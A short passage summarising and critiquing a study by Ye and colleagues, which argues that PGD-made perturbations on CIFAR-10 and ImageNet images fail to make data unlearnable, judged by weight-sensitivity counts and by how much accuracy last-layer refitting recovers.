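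Ye and colleagues argue that PGD-made perturbations don't make data unlearnable, even for classification. They measured how strongly the training loss responds to small changes in a network's weights, and counted weights with a strong response as still able to learn. On CIFAR-10, networks trained on error-minimising noise had 0.19 times as many of these weights as networks trained on clean images, while networks trained on PGD-made perturbations had 1.64 times as many. The measure is questionable, because on a 100-class subset of ImageNet the ratio was above 1 for most perturbations even though accuracy was 5% or lower. The conclusion is still reasonable for the PGD-made set, because refitting the last layer on clean images recovers much of the accuracy. An owner who publishes images perturbed this way therefore still lets others learn many of the features, though not the correct link between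 those features and the labels.
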